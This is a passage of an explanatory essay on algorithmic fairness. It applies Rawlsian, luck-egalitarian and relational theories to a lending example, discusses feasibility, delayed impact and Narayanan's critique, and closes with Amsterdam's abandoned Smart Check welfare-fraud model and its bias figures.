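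Distributive justice also requires that the burden on each person be proportionate to what the procedure achieves, even for those whom a refusal hurts most, and that the combined results fit a just distribution across society. Hinsch would therefore treat the frequent refusal of B's reliable borrowers as a possible injustice in the distribution of loans, but not as a flaw in the procedure.

Hedden's coin predictor is a counterexample to the first part of this view, because its predictive values differ between the two rooms, yet it seems fair to everyone. But Hinsch's distinction between procedure and distribution doesn't depend on which criterion the procedure must meet.

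### What the main theories would ask of the bank

Formal equality of opportunity forbids barriers based on group membership and requires selectors to judge everyone by the same relevant qualifications. If the relevant qualification is an applicant's chance of repaying, the bank should use calibrated scores and one threshold, as it already does. If the qualification is instead whether the applicant would actually repay, the theory supports separation, which the bank violates.

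John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is more demanding. It requires people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it to have the same prospects, whatever social position they were born into. Suppose members of B save less only because they grew up poorer, and talent and willingness are equally common in both groups. If $J$ stands for talent and willingness and $D = 1$ for approval, a group's approval rate is

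$$P(D=1 \mid G=g) = \sum_j P(D=1 \mid J=j, G=g)\,P(J=j \mid G=g).$$

The principle makes the first factor equal across groups, and the assumption about talent makes the second equal. On these premises, demographic parity is necessary, because the approval rates must be equal too. It isn't sufficient, because the bank could also reach it by approving the most talented people in A and the least talented in B. Rawls was writing about jobs and public offices, so applying the principle to loans extends it beyond his own use.

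Rawls's difference principle adds that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. Some researchers build a version of this into individual models, but *Towards Just AI Systems* objects that every model could satisfy the principle separately while society as a whole violated it. For example, a lender's model could benefit its poorest applicants as much as possible without helping the poorest people in society, because they never apply for loans.

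Luck egalitarians think inequalities are unjust when they come from luck rather than from choices people are responsible for. Talent is partly luck, so it can't justify unequal outcomes, but effort can. Because saving is harder for some people than for others, the economist John Roemer compares each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances. The most careful savers in B then count as having made the same effort as the most careful savers in A, even if they have saved less money. Measured this way, effort has the same distribution in every group, which again leads to demographic parity. Luck egalitarianism also supports complaints that no comparison of A and B would reveal, such as one from someone in A who spent their savings on treatment for an illness.

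Relational egalitarians, such as Elizabeth Anderson, care most about whether people can live together as equals, without domination or contempt. This concern doesn't lead directly to any statistical criterion. It might support equal false positive rates where a mistake exposes people to suspicion or intrusion, because officials and neighbours may come to distrust a group whose members are often wrongly flagged. It gives stronger support to protections that none of the criteria measure, such as a right to hear the reasons for a decision and to appeal.

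A fifth approach is to look for ways that decisions could help correct existing injustice. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) calls for a move from "formal" to "substantive" algorithmic fairness, which takes account of the social inequalities surrounding a decision. If B's lower repayment rate results from injustice, this approach could support equal approval rates or even a higher approval rate for B. Anyone using it to justify those rates would also have to show that the loans help the people who get them and that the bank is responsible for correcting the injustice.

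It is hard to settle how much of a country's past injustice a company should have to remedy. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it chose based on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) considers this unjust, but thinks democratic politics, not a fairness definition, should decide the extent of a company's responsibility.

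### Unequal base rates and what is feasible

Calibration and equalized odds both take the groups' base rates as given. The bank could satisfy either one without addressing why 50% of A but only 35% of B repay. Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* discusses the broader complaint that fairness methods, like theories of a perfectly just society, are of little use in a society with deep structural injustice.

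One reply to the impossibility results is that people can change base rates. Political philosophers distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, from soft ones, such as costs and institutions. An imperfect score can't satisfy both sufficiency and separation when base rates differ, and this is a hard constraint, but the difference in base rates is a soft one. In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), Sahlgren argues that collective efforts to remove the inequalities that affect local decisions could make fairness possible over time.

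Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) report in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that Sahlgren also thinks equal base rates are easier to reach in a small, specific population. They reply that even very demanding ideals are achievable if we apply them narrowly enough. In the version of the lending example where the high scorers are the people who save, for instance, 80% of savers repay in both groups. A bank that accepted applications only from savers would face no conflict between the criteria, but half of A and three quarters of B could no longer apply.

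Erman and colleagues conclude that feasibility is an important but limited guide. Considering it can stop developers from pursuing combinations of criteria that nobody can achieve. But people once thought it infeasible to abolish slavery or give women the vote, so a theory that requires only what seems feasible now may require too little. Feasibility also doesn't settle the moral questions of whether to accept less fairness now for more later, or whether a model that serves more people is worth some inequality in base rates.

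### What happens after the decision

Criteria such as equal approval rates also ignore the effects of a decision on the people it concerns. Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model how lending changes a group's average credit rating. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's rating by $u$ points and defaulting lowers it by $d$. Someone whose chance of repaying is $r$ can then expect a change of

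$$ru - (1-r)d,$$

which is positive only if $r > d/(u+d)$. If repayment adds 50 points and default removes 100, a loan helps only people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. In the lending example, it raises a high scorer's rating by 20 points on average and lowers a low scorer's by 70.

| Rule | Loans in B | Average change across B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 250 | +5 points |
| Equal approval rates, with 750 loans in total | 375 | −3.75 points |
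| Equal true positive rates, by lending more in B | 650 | −23 points |

The constraints give B more loans but leave its members with lower ratings, which may make it harder for them to borrow later. Liu and colleagues plot the average change in ratings against the group's approval rate and call this an outcome curve. In this example, the curve for B peaks at an approval rate of 25%, when the bank has approved all the high scorers, and falls below zero at about 32%.

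A constraint can also help. If a bank loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, it refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 75%. Loans would raise the credit ratings of people with a 70% chance by 5 points on average, so a constraint that made the bank lend to them would raise their group's ratings. Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal approval rates and requiring equal true positive rates can each raise a group's ratings, leave them unchanged or lower them.

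Someone who wants to help B could reply that the bank should aim directly to raise B's credit ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest doing this while limiting the bank's losses. But their model covers only one round of lending, and they note that economic conditions may matter more in the long run. A credit rating is also an incomplete measure of welfare, since a borrower who defaults may still have used the money for something urgent.

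### Whether to predict at all

Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still detain people for crimes they might commit, based on scores that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls complaints like this non-comparative, because they concern what each person is owed regardless of how the system treats anyone else.

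Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, equalising a tool's error rates wouldn't justify detaining anyone.

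Narayanan raises a similar problem with automated hiring. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its tool predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video greatly increased the score. A tool that scored people at random could have equal selection rates and still demean applicants by making them perform for it. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work in places like shops and call centres, and an audit of a single tool can't detect that pattern.

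Defenders of statistical criteria can accept all of this. Loi and colleagues describe their principle as only a necessary condition, and Hinsch treats a legitimate purpose as a separate requirement. Part of Narayanan's complaint is that companies gain good publicity from bias audits while avoiding questions about whether their products work. But Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

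### Whether an algorithm can be fair

Narayanan's most general argument is that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because harm and justice depend on the whole system in which people use it. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the scores alone couldn't have predicted the gap between white and Black defendants.

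Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the officials who use a model and the people it affects. Researchers would examine how officials respond to scores, when officials override them, and whether the people affected can appeal. This would require social science methods as well as mathematical definitions.

Hinsch agrees that a predictive algorithm is neither fair nor unfair in itself, but thinks we can judge it once it is part of a social practice. Statistical criteria can also apply to a system's final decisions instead of its scores. The Kentucky evidence, for example, compares how release rates changed for Black and white defendants. The argument is therefore strongest against certifying a model before anyone knows how people will use it, and weaker when a bank's decisions follow automatically from a score. Narayanan still considers the criteria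 useful as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination, but opposes treating them as constraints to satisfy.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model shows how these objections apply in practice. When people apply for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do this first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*,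 the city's public description of the model, staff would check every application the model flagged and make the final decision.

Removing these features didn't remove the disparities. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
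| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But this measure doesn't compare equally deserving people. If people whose applications need no investigation have an equal claim to be left alone, Loi and colleagues' principle supports equalising the third measure, the false positive rate. The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 37% and 28%. Hinsch's criterion concerns the fourth measure, by which the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants.

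The first version was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data to correct this, and the false positive shares became nearly equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the fourth measure.

In a 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers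 flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. Members of the project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

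Some critics would have objected even if the constraint had held. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city to end the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This resembles Hinsch's demand for proportionate burdens, which equal error rates can't satisfy. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

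Stopping the model didn't make the process fair. Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to a biased human process was also a decision. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
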